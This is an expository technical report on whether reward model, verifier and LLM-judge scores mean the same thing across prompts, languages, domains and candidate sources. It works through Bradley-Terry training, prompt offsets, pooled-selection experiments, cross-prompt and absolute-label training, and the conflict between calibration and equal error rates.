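# Comparing reward model scores across domains, languages and candidate sources

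## What a reward score is and which groups are compared

A reward model is trained to take a prompt and a response and return a single number that represents the response's quality. Language model developers use these scores to select training data, guide further training and decide which answers reach users. Verifiers, which estimate whether a solution is correct, have similar uses, as do LLM judges, which are general language models prompted to rate a response or choose between two. "Evaluator" is a common word for all three. An evaluator will score almost any text, so it is easy to compare its scores for very different answers, but much less clear when those scores mean the same thing.

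Consider a filter that keeps every answer scoring above 2. The pool holds answers in English and in Hindi, solutions to mathematics problems and casual chat, and the output of several models. An English solution to an algebra problem scores 2.4 and stays. A Hindi reply to someone asking how to store mangoes scores 1.7 and goes. If the Hindi reply really is the worse answer, the filter has done its job. But suppose the reward model scores Hindi chat 0.7 lower than English mathematics of the same quality. Then the two answers are equally good, and the filter has held one of them to a stricter standard. For the 2 to mean the same thing throughout, an answer right at the cut-off would have to be equally good whatever its language, its subject and the model that wrote it. (There are two standard ways to make this condition exact, calibration within groups and measurement invariance, and they can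 conflict.)

A global threshold is a cut-off that applies to every group. Each response to be scored is a candidate, and a group's acceptance rate is the share of its candidates that score above the threshold. Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) list deployed output filters and safety gates among the places where practitioners set such a threshold, in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*. Practitioners usually pick the number that gives a target acceptance rate, then apply it broadly.

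*EuroLLM-9B* (2025), the technical report on a language model for European languages, describes a real filter of this kind. The developers gathered conversations from public collections of chat, mathematics and multilingual instructions, with answers from Qwen 2, Llama 3 and Phi 3 among other models. They scored the conversations with a reward model, ArmoRM-v0.1, and removed responses below 0.08, except where a hard-to-read prompt had skewed the score. In a footnote, they acknowledge that reward models give uncalibrated scores, but say 0.08 was a good balance between quality and the amount of data kept. They also report a correlation above 0.7 between ArmoRM's scores for English examples and for translations of them. This is some evidence that ArmoRM ranks examples similarly across languages, but the correlation would be the same if every translated example scored a full point lower, so it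 doesn't show whether 0.08 marks the same quality in each language.

*Fixing It in Post* (2025), which compares datasets for training chat models, includes reward scores by task for one of them, Tulu. Mathematics and coding answers got almost only non-negative scores, with a peak between about 1 and 3, while scores for answers to information-seeking prompts centred closer to zero. The researchers suggest that a cut-off at 0 or 1 may yield a cleaner subset, which mathematics and coding would dominate. But the scores alone can't show whether the mathematics and coding answers are better or the reward model's scale is higher for those subjects, because the distributions would look the same either way.

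### What each kind of evaluator puts out

A reward model's score has no upper or lower limit, so a score of 2 is high or low only relative to other scores from the same model. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a recipe for training reasoning models, penalizes responses that slip into another language when the prompt is entirely in English. Because there is no worst possible score to assign, it gives these responses the lowest score in the current batch minus 10.

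Verifiers output a verdict or a probability. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, sampled 100 solutions to each training problem from a language model, labelled each solution as correct or incorrect by its final answer, and trained a second model to predict the label. At test time they sampled 100 new solutions per problem and returned the one the verifier ranked highest. Some solutions that reached the right answer through flawed reasoning were also labelled correct.

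Later verifiers are often generative. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes these as writing a critique, whereas the older design outputs a numerical probability. A common way to get a number from a generative verifier is to measure how likely its critique is to begin with a word such as "Correct". *Generative Verifiers* (2024) uses a similar method. The model reads a problem, a solution and a question asking whether the answer is correct, and the score is the probability it gives to the token "Yes".

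Some verifiers output a probability at every token (a word or piece of a word), and the developer must combine these into one score, so a verifier's score between 0 and 1 isn't always the probability that the whole answer is correct. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook by Nathan Lambert, lists the mean, the minimum and the product among the options. For a toy answer with token probabilities 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6, the mean is 0.8, the minimum is 0.6 and the product is about 0.49. A threshold of 0.5 would keep this answer under the mean or the minimum but reject it under the product. With the product, each extra token with a probability below 1 also lowers the score, so an answer can score lower just because it is longer.

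LLM judges usually rate on a fixed scale defined in the prompt. In *FineInstructions* (2026), a project that turns web documents into instruction data, a small judge model rates answers from 1 (irrelevant or off-topic) to 5 (addresses the query with nothing extraneous or vague), and the pipeline keeps those rated 4 or above. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026), a larger successor to the 9B model, used a judge to grade synthetic mathematics answers and kept those that scored at least 9 out of 10. Fixed end points rule out scores like 40 or −40, but they don't guarantee that a judge uses the points in between the same way for every kind of answer. The scale is also coarse. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) asked judges for ratings from 1 to 10 and found that they tended to give several candidates for the same prompt the same rating.

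A judge can also compare two responses directly and name the better one or declare a tie. Neither response gets a score, so there is nothing to compare with a threshold.

### How a reward model learns from pairs

People find it easier to say which of two responses is better than to put a number on either, and the usual training data for a reward model consists of such choices: a prompt, the response that the annotator chose and the one they rejected. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking by paired comparison, turns choices into scores. It gives every item a positive strength and sets the probability that A beats B to A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If the strength of a response is e raised to the power of its score r, this becomes

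P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Say A scores 2.5 and B scores 1.0. The difference is 1.5, and sigmoid(1.5) is about 0.82, so the model predicts that A wins 82% of the time. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the annotator's choice. It is about 0.20 if the annotator chose A, and about 1.70 if they chose B. Training adjusts the network to make this loss small across the dataset.

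Now let A score 4.5 and B score 3.0. The difference is still 1.5, so the prediction is still 82% and the loss doesn't change. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* puts it this way: "Only differences in scores matter". But the filter from the opening example, which kept only A in the first case, now keeps both. The loss for this pair doesn't determine whether the cutoff of 2 falls between the two scores or below both.

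Any shared scale for responses to different prompts comes from how the reward model's network generalises. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) contrast reward modelling with public arenas, where people vote between the answers of competing chatbots. In the arena data they cite, 130 chatbots met in over 1.7 million comparisons, more than 26,000 each on average, which is plenty to estimate every chatbot's score directly, up to a constant that could be added to all of them. In reward modelling, an annotator typically compares each response once, with one other response, so its score depends mostly on what the network has learned from other pairs with similar features. Developers also commonly collect comparisons only between responses to the same prompt, so no annotator compares the Hindi mango reply with the English algebra solution.

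Sun and colleagues don't consider this a defect for the usual purpose, which is to help a developer pick out good responses. They think a reward model only has to rank responses correctly, so any order-preserving transformation of the true reward will do. That is reasonable for choosing the best response, but such a transformation can turn a 2 into a 20 or a 0.2, so a fixed threshold needs more than the correct order.

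Verifier scores are somewhat better suited to comparison across prompts. Each training label applies to a single solution, not to a comparison between responses to the same prompt, and the loss pushes the output towards 1 for correct solutions and 0 for incorrect ones. An output of 0.7 is therefore intended to mean the same thing on every prompt, whereas a reward of 2 has no such intended meaning. Whether a given verifier's outputs have the intended meaning in every group has to be tested.

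### Pairwise accuracy and the benchmarks that report it

The standard measure of a reward model is pairwise accuracy, which is how often it gives the better of two responses to the same prompt a higher score. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) was the first widely used benchmark built around this measure. Each item is a prompt with a chosen and a rejected response. The reward model scores each response separately, and the result counts as correct if the chosen response scores higher. Random scoring would be correct 50% of the time. The four core sections cover ordinary chat, harder chat with trick questions, safety (where the better response may be a refusal) and reasoning, which pairs correct code or mathematics with flawed versions. A fifth section draws on older preference datasets.

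RewardBench 2 is harder and has 1,865 prompts in six domains: factuality, precise instruction following, mathematics, safety, focus (staying on the topic of the question) and ties. Outside the ties domain, a reward model must score one correct response above three incorrect ones, so random scoring gets 25%. The 102 ties prompts have many valid answers, as with "Name a color of the rainbow". On these, a reward model earns credit for scoring all the correct answers above all the incorrect ones, and for keeping the gap between correct and incorrect larger than the spread among the correct answers. Ties is the only domain in either benchmark where the size of score differences counts as well as their direction.

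These accuracies are useful for predicting how well a reward model will choose among responses to the same prompt. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models pick the best of 16 responses to every prompt in a set of standard tests, and found a correlation of 0.87 between the quality of the picks and the RewardBench 2 score. But both benchmarks, including the ties, only compare responses to the same prompt. If a reward model added 10 points to all its mathematics scores, its accuracy would not change in any domain. A developer who reads 95% for both chat and mathematics therefore knows that the model orders answers well in each domain, but not whether a score of 2 in chat is equivalent to a 2 in mathematics.

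### Which groups a pool contains

A group, for these purposes, is a set of candidates that share a language, a domain, a source or a style.

- Language is the most visible of the four, though some responses mix two languages and belong clearly to neither group.
- Domain means the subject or the type of task, such as mathematics, code, safety or open-ended chat. What counts as a good answer varies with it. A proof is right or wrong, while a birthday poem can be better or worse in many ways.
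- The candidate source is the model or person that wrote the response.
- Style covers how a response presents its content: its length, its formatting, its tone. Style is the hardest to pin down, because a clear layout can be part of what makes an answer good.

Pools mix these groups because developers want models that do many things, and they gather data wherever they can find it. *EuroLLM-22B* describes a model meant to support 35 languages, including Hindi. Its developers took prompts from public datasets, had several open models answer them and used a reward model to select the best response. After they added other collections, they had about 10.6 million training examples, of which 60% were in English, 20% were in other languages and 20% were code, mathematics and science. Developers sometimes adjust a cut-off by group. When the EuroLLM developers filtered translated sentence pairs with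 a tool named Bicleaner, they required a score of 0.6 for Portuguese and 0.5 for every other language.

The groups in a pool also tend to overlap unevenly. For *EuroLLM-9B*, the developers filled gaps in less-represented languages with synthetic examples from Llama 3 or an earlier EuroLLM model, so a candidate's language in that data partly indicates its source. In RewardBench 2, models that specialise in mathematics generated some of the answers in the mathematics domain but none elsewhere, and the safety domain includes output from a model that the researchers chose for its weak safeguards. If Hindi answers score lower than English ones in a pool like this, the cause may be the language, the model that generated most of the Hindi answers, or the subjects that Hindi speakers asked about.

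### Two reward models do not share a scale

This report compares the scores one reward model gives to several groups of answers. A 2 from one reward model does not equal a 2 from another. Malik and colleagues note that reward models may have widely different score ranges, so they converted scores to ranks before comparing models. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) uses the standard deviation of each model's rewards to correct for "arbitrary differences in reward scale between reward models".

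This kind of rescaling doesn't change how groups compare. Suppose a reward model's scores average 1.5 for English answers and 0.5 for Hindi answers, with an overall mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation turns the two averages into 0.25 and −0.25. The scores now have the same mean and spread as those of any other reward model rescaled the same way, but the Hindi average is still half a standard deviation below the English average.

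## Which uses of a score need it to be comparable across prompts

Rescaling a reward model moves all its scores together, but scores can also move one prompt at a time. Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x, and let c(x) be a prompt offset, an amount added to the score of every response to x. It may be different for every prompt. The new score is

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x).

For two responses A and B to the same prompt, the offset appears twice and drops out:

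r′(x, A) − r′(x, B) = [r(x, A) + c(x)] − [r(x, B) + c(x)] = r(x, A) − r(x, B).

The Bradley-Terry loss and pairwise accuracy depend only on differences between scores for the same prompt, so adding a constant to all of a prompt's scores changes neither of them. It also does not change the outcome of best-of-n, in which a developer samples n responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, concludes that the reward's "zero level is arbitrary for each prompt".

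Suppose prompt A has two responses that score 1.0 and 0.2, and prompt B has two that score 0.8 and 0.1. Best-of-2 picks the responses that score 1.0 and 0.8, and so does a filter that keeps the top two of all four. Adding 3 to both of A's scores makes them 4.0 and 3.2. Best-of-2 still picks the same responses, but the filter now keeps both responses to A and neither response to B.

*Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) proves the same result for an offset that depends on anything the responses to a prompt have in common. Responses to a Hindi prompt are usually all in Hindi, so a reward model that scores Hindi chat 0.7 too low has a prompt offset. The loss would be the same with or without this offset, no matter how many comparisons between Hindi replies to the same prompt a developer collected.

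### Uses that cancel the offset

Best-of-n is the simplest case. Reinforcement learning takes a little more algebra. Here the developer trains a language model (the policy, π) to write higher-scoring responses, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the model it started as (the reference, π_ref). The quantity to maximise, averaged over prompts, is

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x)),

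where the first term is the policy's expected score, KL is a standard measure of how far two probability distributions differ, and β sets the strength of the penalty. An offset raises this quantity by the average of c(x) over the prompts. The increase is the same for every policy, so the best policy stays the best. The formula for that policy leads to the same conclusion:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

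where Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over all possible responses, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. An offset multiplies the numerator by e^(c(x)/β) and multiplies Z(x) by the same factor, so the two cancel.

This result is about the best policy, which actual training approaches in noisy steps. In the simplest method, each step multiplies a response's score by the gradient of its log-probability. Those gradients average to zero over the policy's own responses, so an offset leaves the average step unchanged, but it can make individual steps larger and noisier. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives stable reinforcement learning as one reason to want scores that are comparable across prompts. The offset no longer cancels if training applies the same cap to rewards on all prompts, such as a cap of 5, or compares scores from different prompts. The penalty in Nemotron-Cascade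 does the latter if the batch contains several prompts, because it depends on the lowest score in the batch.

Group-relative methods, such as GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), subtract the offset explicitly. They sample several responses to one prompt and convert each score into an advantage, which is the score minus the group's mean, usually divided by the group's standard deviation. For prompt A, the mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so the advantages are +1 and −1. Adding 3 to both scores raises the mean to 3.6 but leaves the standard deviation and the advantages unchanged. Dividing by the standard deviation also removes differences in scale, so doubling both scores would not change the advantages either. For the KL-regularised policy, however, doubling one prompt's scores is equivalent to halving β for that prompt, which lets the policy drift further from the reference.

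### Uses that do not

Filtering a pool of responses and applying a global threshold both compare scores across prompts, so an offset between prompts' scores can change the result. Whether other uses need comparable scores depends on the details.

A router decides which model should handle a request. Suppose a small model answers every request first, and the router sends the requests with the lowest-scoring answers to a larger model. If the reward model scores Hindi answers too low, more Hindi requests go to the larger model, whether or not the small model is worse at Hindi. But if the router gets an answer from both models and takes the one with the higher score, it is doing best-of-2, and the Hindi offset doesn't affect the choice because it lowers both scores equally.

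An offset in a prompt's scores doesn't change how two language models rank by mean score if both answer the same prompts, because it raises both means equally, but it can change the ranking if they answer different prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski split 356 prompts into a shorter and a longer half. All 17 evaluators they tested gave lower average scores to responses in the longer half, by 0.02 to 0.39 standard deviations, although human ratings of the two halves were about the same. They also gave five language models different mixes of prompts, in twenty arrangements. Depending on the reward model, the ranking by mean score differed from the ranking on the full set in 0 to 12 of the twenty. Some of those changes may reflect how hard the prompts were. Subtracting an estimate of each prompt's average score didn't clearly improve the rankings.

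| Use | What it compares | Does a prompt offset matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy, best-of-n | Responses to one prompt | No |
| KL-regularised reinforcement learning | Policies on the same prompts | Not for the best policy, but it can add noise |
| Group-relative advantages | Each response with the mean for its prompt | No |
| Mean scores on identical prompts | Models on the same prompts | No |
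| Mean scores on different prompts | Models or groups on different prompts | Yes |
| Keeping the top share of a pool | Responses to different prompts | Yes |
| Global threshold | Every response with one number | Yes |
| Routing the lowest-scoring answers | Answers to different prompts | Yes |

Prompt offsets don't affect the uses marked "No", but other kinds of mismatch can. Suppose a developer runs best-of-n over answers from several models, and the reward model adds 0.5 to any answer written in the style of one of them. That model's answer, worth 0.8, scores 1.3 and beats another model's answer worth 1.0. The bonus depends on the response rather than the prompt, so it doesn't cancel, and best-of-n over several models still needs scores that are comparable between candidate sources. Same-prompt comparisons can reveal this problem if they compare answers from different sources.

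### What pooled selection loses

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's protocol, Poolwise, tests a reward model on pooled selection. The tester pools responses to many prompts, where each response has a score and an independent quality label, and keeps a fixed share with the highest scores. The result is the average quality label of the responses kept. Pairwise accuracy within prompts is a separate result.

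The main pool has 378 prompts from HelpSteer, a public dataset, with four responses each. One person rated each response from 0 to 4 for helpfulness. Keeping 30% of the pool leaves 454 responses. Their average rating would be 2.83 if they were chosen at random and 3.73 if they were the ones people rated highest. Six open reward models, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters, selected sets that averaged between 3.20 and 3.33.

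Most of their shortfall came from comparisons across prompts. The researchers kept each model's ranking of responses within every prompt but used the ratings, in hindsight, to choose how many responses to take from each prompt. This would have added 0.36 to 0.48 points. Correcting the rankings within prompts as well would have added only another 0.035 to 0.055. The room for real improvement is probably smaller, because each response had a single rating and lucky ratings inflate gains calculated in hindsight.

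To test whether training can improve selection, they used the fact that an ordinary squared-error loss splits into two parts. Take a prompt whose responses have human ratings h and model scores r. The average squared error is

(variance of the errors r − h within the prompt) + (mean score − mean rating)².

If two responses have ratings of 4 and 2 and the model scores them 3 and 1, both errors are −1. The first part is zero because the model gets the order and the gap right. The second part is (2 − 3)² = 1, which penalises the model for scoring both responses a point too low.

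The researchers trained three versions of a small reward model that differed only in the mean term. One used the correct mean rating for each prompt, one used mean ratings shuffled between prompts, and one had no mean term. They trained on 5,239 HelpSteer prompts with four responses each, repeated every run with five random seeds, and tested on 1,123 other prompts.

| Model size and version | Mean rating of the 30% kept | Pairwise accuracy |
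|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, correct means | 3.345 | 75.3% |
| 1.7B, shuffled means | 3.234 | 74.7% |
| 1.7B, no mean term | 3.226 | 76.1% |
| 0.6B, correct means | 3.297 | 73.4% |
| 0.6B, shuffled means | 3.175 | 73.7% |
| 0.6B, no mean term | 3.202 | 74.2% |

At both model sizes, the version with no mean term had the highest pairwise accuracy but selected worse responses than the version with correct means. For the larger model, the gap in selection was 0.118 points (interval 0.072 to 0.160), in the same direction for every seed. A developer who chose among these versions by pairwise accuracy would have picked the wrong one for filtering.

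That reversal did not appear in every experiment. When the researchers trained on response pairs from HelpSteer2, a later dataset, the version with correct means was best at both tasks. But the same runs included a Bradley-Terry model that fell behind mainly in pooled selection. At 1.7 billion parameters, its pairwise accuracy was 66.8%, against 68.1% for the version with correct means, a difference small enough to be chance. Picking the best of four responses also gave nearly equal results. In pooled selection, the Bradley-Terry model's choices averaged 3.04 and the other model's 3.22.

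### Why subtracting the prompt's average can hurt

To remove the possibly arbitrary offset from each prompt's scores, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski generated twelve extra responses to the prompt with two small language models, scored them, and subtracted their mean score from every candidate's score. This kept the order within each prompt the same but made selection worse for all six reward models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on the HelpSteer pool. Two commercial LLM judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, lost 0.10 and 0.22 points.

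In the worst case, the subtraction replaced half of the selected responses, and the average rating of that half fell from 3.31 to 2.65. Because the other half stayed the same, the average for the whole selection fell by half as much, which is the 0.33-point loss. Across the six models, the subtraction resulted in 29 to 102 fewer selected responses from the third of prompts with the best candidates and 28 to 91 more from the third with the worst.

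A prompt's average score therefore contains useful information, even though the Bradley-Terry loss doesn't require it to. Some prompts get better answers than others, and the scores partly reflect this because of how the network generalises. Subtracting the average removes this real difference in quality along with any arbitrary offset. Corrections by language or domain can fail in the same way. Results on two other pools mostly agreed. On 541 instruction-following prompts, with compliance checked by a program, the share of selected responses that passed fell by 6 to 11 percentage points after the subtraction. On summaries of 500 news articles, five of the six models selected worse summaries, though for one of them the decline was within the margin of error. The sixth, ArmoRM, barely changed.

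More careful adjustments didn't help much either. The researchers fitted formulas that weighted the prompt's reference average and a response's distance from it separately, then tested them on other prompts. The best of all the adjustments they fitted improved on the raw scores by 0.024 points, and the interval for that gain included zero.

None of this establishes that raw scores are on a common scale. A useful check is the share of score variation that lies between prompts. This share would be 1 if all responses to a prompt got the same score, and about 0 if every prompt had the same average score. On HelpSteer2, the six reward models had shares of 0.34 to 0.64, while human ratings had a share of −0.01 (the estimate can fall slightly below zero when the true share is about zero). On HelpSteer, 18 evaluators had shares of 0.45 to 0.65, compared with 0.26 for human ratings. The HelpSteer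 gap is less certain because noise in single ratings lowers the human share. Correcting for that noise gives a human share between 0.32 and 0.55, depending on the assumed reliability of the raters. HelpSteer2 ratings combine several raters, and a similar correction leaves their share near zero.

So the scores vary between prompts more than the human ratings do, at least on HelpSteer2, and part of that variation is useful for selection. When the researchers replaced every prompt with one generic instruction, such as "Please respond.", the scores still clustered by original prompt, presumably because responses to the same request resemble one another. But the correlation between a prompt's average score and its average human rating fell from 0.40–0.58 to between −0.03 and 0.15, which suggests that the reward models needed the original request as input to identify which prompts had good answers.

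Thresholds carried over well within a dataset but poorly between datasets. The researchers set a threshold for each reward model that accepted 30% of the responses in one half of HelpSteer. These thresholds accepted 26% to 35% of the other half. On HelpSteer2, they accepted 46% to 60% of responses for five of the six models. The HelpSteer2 responses came from different sources and may have been better, so a higher acceptance rate isn't necessarily an error. For one Skywork model, the accepted responses had about the same average rating as those accepted from HelpSteer. For the DPA model, the share of accepted responses with a rating below 2 rose from 0.4% to 8.0% in one direction of the test and from 1.7% to 8.5% in the other. Different raters scored the two datasets using different procedures, so a rating of 2 may not mean quite the same in both.

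It is still unclear how much a finished language model benefits from better selection. The researchers filtered a training pool twice, once by raw scores and once by scores with the reference averages subtracted, and trained a language model on each set. The two sets overlapped by only 30%, but LLM judges found no clear difference between the two models. The judges often changed their verdict when the order of the two answers changed, so this test could have missed a real effect.

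### Agreement overall, disagreement within prompts

Conversely, an evaluator's scores can identify which prompts have good answers but be a poor guide for choosing among the answers to one prompt. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) studied 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, with four responses to each from versions of Llama. GPT-5 rated every response from 0 to 100. Its ratings had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference labels, which many developers would consider acceptable. But using the ratings to pick the best of the four responses achieved only 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect choice would have achieved.

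To explain the gap, Landesberg splits each rating into the average for its prompt and the response's deviation from that average, and does the same with the reference labels. Only the deviations matter for best-of-n. Their correlation was 0.27. The averages dominated the overall figure because most of the variation was between prompts: 74% for the judge and 81% for the reference labels. The contribution of each part to the overall correlation follows from these numbers. The deviations contribute

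0.27 × √(0.26 × 0.19) ≈ 0.06,

and the prompt averages contribute the other 0.41.

That 0.41 is useful for filtering a pool, because filtering works better when the score reflects which prompts have good answers. Landesberg likewise considers overall agreement a reasonable measure for comparing whole models across many prompts. It would be a mistake to treat 0.47 as evidence about best-of-n, or 76% pairwise accuracy as evidence about filtering, so an evaluator meant for both uses needs both tests.

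Ties made the judge's choices worse. GPT-5 used only about 20 different ratings, and it gave both responses the same rating in 67% of same-prompt pairs. On a matched set of 7,000 pairs, asking it directly which response was better cut ties from 60% to 4%, and the share of the possible improvement achieved rose from 21% to 61%. However, that set included 500 easy pairs, and direct comparison did worse than separate ratings in a stricter test with four candidates and a fixed budget.

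Calibration that preserves order can raise the overall correlation, but it can't improve the ranking within a prompt. Landesberg adjusted the ratings of five judges with functions that never reverse an order. This raised the overall correlation by about 23% on average and left best-of-n essentially unchanged, because best-of-n depends only on the order within each prompt. All five judges had a higher correlation overall than within prompts, but both figures varied a lot between judges. GPT-5.2 had 0.87 overall and 0.70 within prompts, while Llama-3.3-70B had 0.31 and 0.23. The overall correlation also depends on the choice of candidates. Adding one deliberately unhelpful response per prompt raised GPT-5's overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82, although the judge was no better at telling the similar responses apart.

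### Training that ties prompts together

A loss can determine the offsets if some of its training signal relates scores for different prompts, for example when annotators compare responses to different prompts. The Bradley-Terry formula works for these comparisons too, but the offsets no longer cancel, because they change the difference between the two scores by c(x₁) − c(x₂). If the comparisons connect all the prompts, directly or through a chain, the scores are determined except for a single constant added to all of them, which doesn't affect which responses rank highest in a pool.

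Sun and colleagues recommend cross-prompt comparisons for a different reason: annotators find them easier to label correctly. Two answers from one model to one prompt are often about equally good, which makes annotators more likely to mislabel them. Under fairly mild assumptions about how quality varies, they prove that random pairs from different prompts get more accurate labels on average. In their experiments, reward models trained on 40,000 cross-prompt comparisons beat those trained on the same number of same-prompt comparisons. The advantage was large when the two responses to a prompt were similar, and mostly disappeared when they were very different. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, tested eight ways to choose which pairs to label and found that cross-prompt pairs made better use of the labels in most cases.

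Both studies measured success by ranking or choosing responses within prompts, so their results don't show whether the scores became comparable across prompts. Both also used another reward model in place of human annotators. If that model has arbitrary offsets of its own, the new model will learn them from the cross-prompt labels. Human annotators avoid this problem, but they have the harder task of deciding whether, for example, advice on storing mangoes is better than a solution to an algebra problem, and different people may weigh usefulness and correctness differently.

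Another option is to train on ratings, as in the experiment with correct prompt means. A squared-error loss pulls each score towards its rating, so an offset increases the loss unless it matches a real difference between the ratings of different prompts. This only works if the ratings are absolute. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also trained a version on HelpSteer2 pairs with targets of 1 for the preferred response and 0 for the other. Every pair then has the same average target, 0.5, however good or bad its responses are. At 1.7 billion parameters, the responses this version selected averaged 3.05, about the same as for Bradley-Terry and well below the 3.22 from training on the actual ratings. Even actual ratings only provide a common scale if raters apply it consistently, and a 4 from the people who rate Hindi answers may not mean the same as a 4 from those who rate English ones.

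WildReward takes its absolute labels from users' replies in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Peng and colleagues had a language model classify what the user wrote after each response. They removed neutral cases, which left about 186,000 examples labeled on four levels, from explicit rejection (1) to explicit satisfaction (4). The reward model estimates the probabilities that the label is above 1, above 2 and above 3, and the score is 1 plus their sum. For example, probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 give a score of 2.6, which is the expected value of the label. This method, ordinal regression, uses the order of the levels without assuming that the steps between them are equal.

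To test comparability, the researchers took 948 responses from other WildChat conversations, each with positive or negative user feedback. They measured how often a randomly chosen positive response outscored a randomly chosen negative one, usually from a different conversation. An offset that varies by prompt can change this measure but not pairwise accuracy. WildReward did significantly better than the reward models trained on preference pairs, which supports the case for absolute labels. But the test labels came from nearly the same process as WildReward's training labels, which gave it an advantage. Peng and colleagues also report good calibration, with an average error of 2.76%, but this measures how well the gap between two scores predicts which response is better, so an offset would not affect it.

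User feedback can introduce its own offsets, because in some situations people complain about good answers. Peng and colleagues found that users often reacted badly when a chatbot correctly refused a harmful request, and they corrected about 572 such labels. Without that correction, the smaller WildReward model's accuracy on test pairs where refusing was right fell from 90.4% to 28.5%. It would be harder to notice a similar offset if users complained more readily about either mathematics or casual chat than about the other.

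Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested the 8-billion-parameter WildReward using labels from HelpSteer's raters. The responses it selected averaged 3.24, within the 3.20 to 3.33 range of the six other reward models, three of which were trained only on preference pairs.

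## Two meanings of "the same score" and why they conflict

Developers who train on absolute labels want a score to mean the same thing for every prompt and every group, but this goal has two readings. For a developer who sees a score of 0.8, it means that the answer is equally likely to be correct whether it is in English or Hindi. For someone who writes a correct answer, it means that the answer would get the same score in either language. An evaluator can meet one of these conditions without meeting the other.

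Write S for the score, G for the group and Y for quality, where Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. The condition that runs from score to quality is

P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = g) = f(s) for every group g.

In one sense, "the same score" means that the fraction of candidates with score s that are correct, f(s), is the same in every group. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026), a paper on the limits of fairness criteria, calls this condition by its standard name, sufficiency. Because f can be any function, scores don't have to be probabilities, so a reward model can meet the condition too. For example, if 70% of the answers scoring 2 are correct in both English and Hindi, a score of 2 means the same in both languages. Calibration within groups is the special case f(s) = s, in which 70% of candidates scored 0.7 are correct in every group.

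The condition that runs from quality to score is

P(S ≤ s | Y = y, G = g) = P(S ≤ s | Y = y) for every group g and every s.

This is measurement invariance, a term from psychological testing. Correct answers get the same distribution of scores in every group, and so do incorrect answers. Any threshold therefore rejects the same share of correct answers in each group (the false negative rate) and accepts the same share of incorrect ones (the false positive rate). Fairness researchers call this equal error rates, or separation. If quality has more than two levels, the condition must hold at each level.

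### A calibrated verifier with unequal error rates

Suppose a verifier gives only two scores, 0.8 and 0.1, and is calibrated for two candidate sources. A strong model gets 50% of its answers right, and a weak model gets 20% right. If a share x of the strong model's answers score 0.8, calibration requires

0.8x + 0.1(1 − x) = 0.5,

so x is 4/7. For the weak model the right-hand side is 0.2, and x is 1/7. With 700 answers from each model, the counts are as follows.

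| | Strong model | Weak model |
|---|---|---|
| Answers scoring 0.8 | 400, of which 320 correct | 100, of which 80 correct |
| Answers scoring 0.1 | 300, of which 30 correct | 600, of which 60 correct |
| Correct answers accepted at a threshold of 0.5 | 320 of 350 (91%) | 80 of 140 (57%) |
| Incorrect answers accepted at a threshold of 0.5 | 80 of 350 (23%) | 20 of 560 (4%) |

A score of 0.8 means an 80% chance of being correct whichever model wrote the answer. But the strong model's answers are much more likely to get that score than the weak model's, both among correct answers and among incorrect ones.

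A different verifier might accept 90% of correct answers and 10% of incorrect ones from both models. Its error rates are the same for both, but 90% of the strong model's accepted answers are correct, compared with only 69% of the weak model's. The weak model produces four incorrect answers for every correct one, so incorrect answers make up a larger share of those the verifier accepts.

### The impossibility theorem

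Modern work on this conflict began with a dispute over COMPAS, a program that scores criminal defendants in the United States on their risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk label. Its developer replied that defendants with the same score reoffended at the same rate in both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, examined the records of 6,150 defendants and found that both claims held, at least approximately. The base rates of reoffending in these records were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants.

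Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that the conflict is almost unavoidable. In the terms used here, their three conditions are:

1. The scores are calibrated within groups.
2. Incorrect candidates have the same average score in every group.
3. Correct candidates have the same average score in every group.

The last two conditions are weaker than measurement invariance, because only the averages have to match.

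The proof takes a few lines. Let p be a group's base rate, u the average score of its correct candidates and v the average score of its incorrect ones. Calibration makes the group's overall average score equal to p, because a fraction s of the candidates at each score s are correct. So

p·u + (1 − p)·v = p,

which rearranges to

v / (1 − u) = p / (1 − p).

If two groups have the same u and v, the left side is the same for both, so their base rates must be equal. The exception is u = 1, where the division is impossible. The first equation then gives v = 0, so every correct candidate scores 1 and every incorrect one scores 0. The three conditions can therefore all hold only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. In the example, u and v are 0.74 and 0.26 for the strong model and 0.5 and 0.125 for the weak one.

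Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that all three conditions can hold even approximately only if the base rates are approximately equal or prediction is approximately perfect. A better verifier does reduce the conflict. If the two scores in the example were 0.98 and 0.02, a calibrated verifier would accept 98% of the strong model's correct answers and 92% of the weak model's, a gap of 6 percentage points instead of 34.

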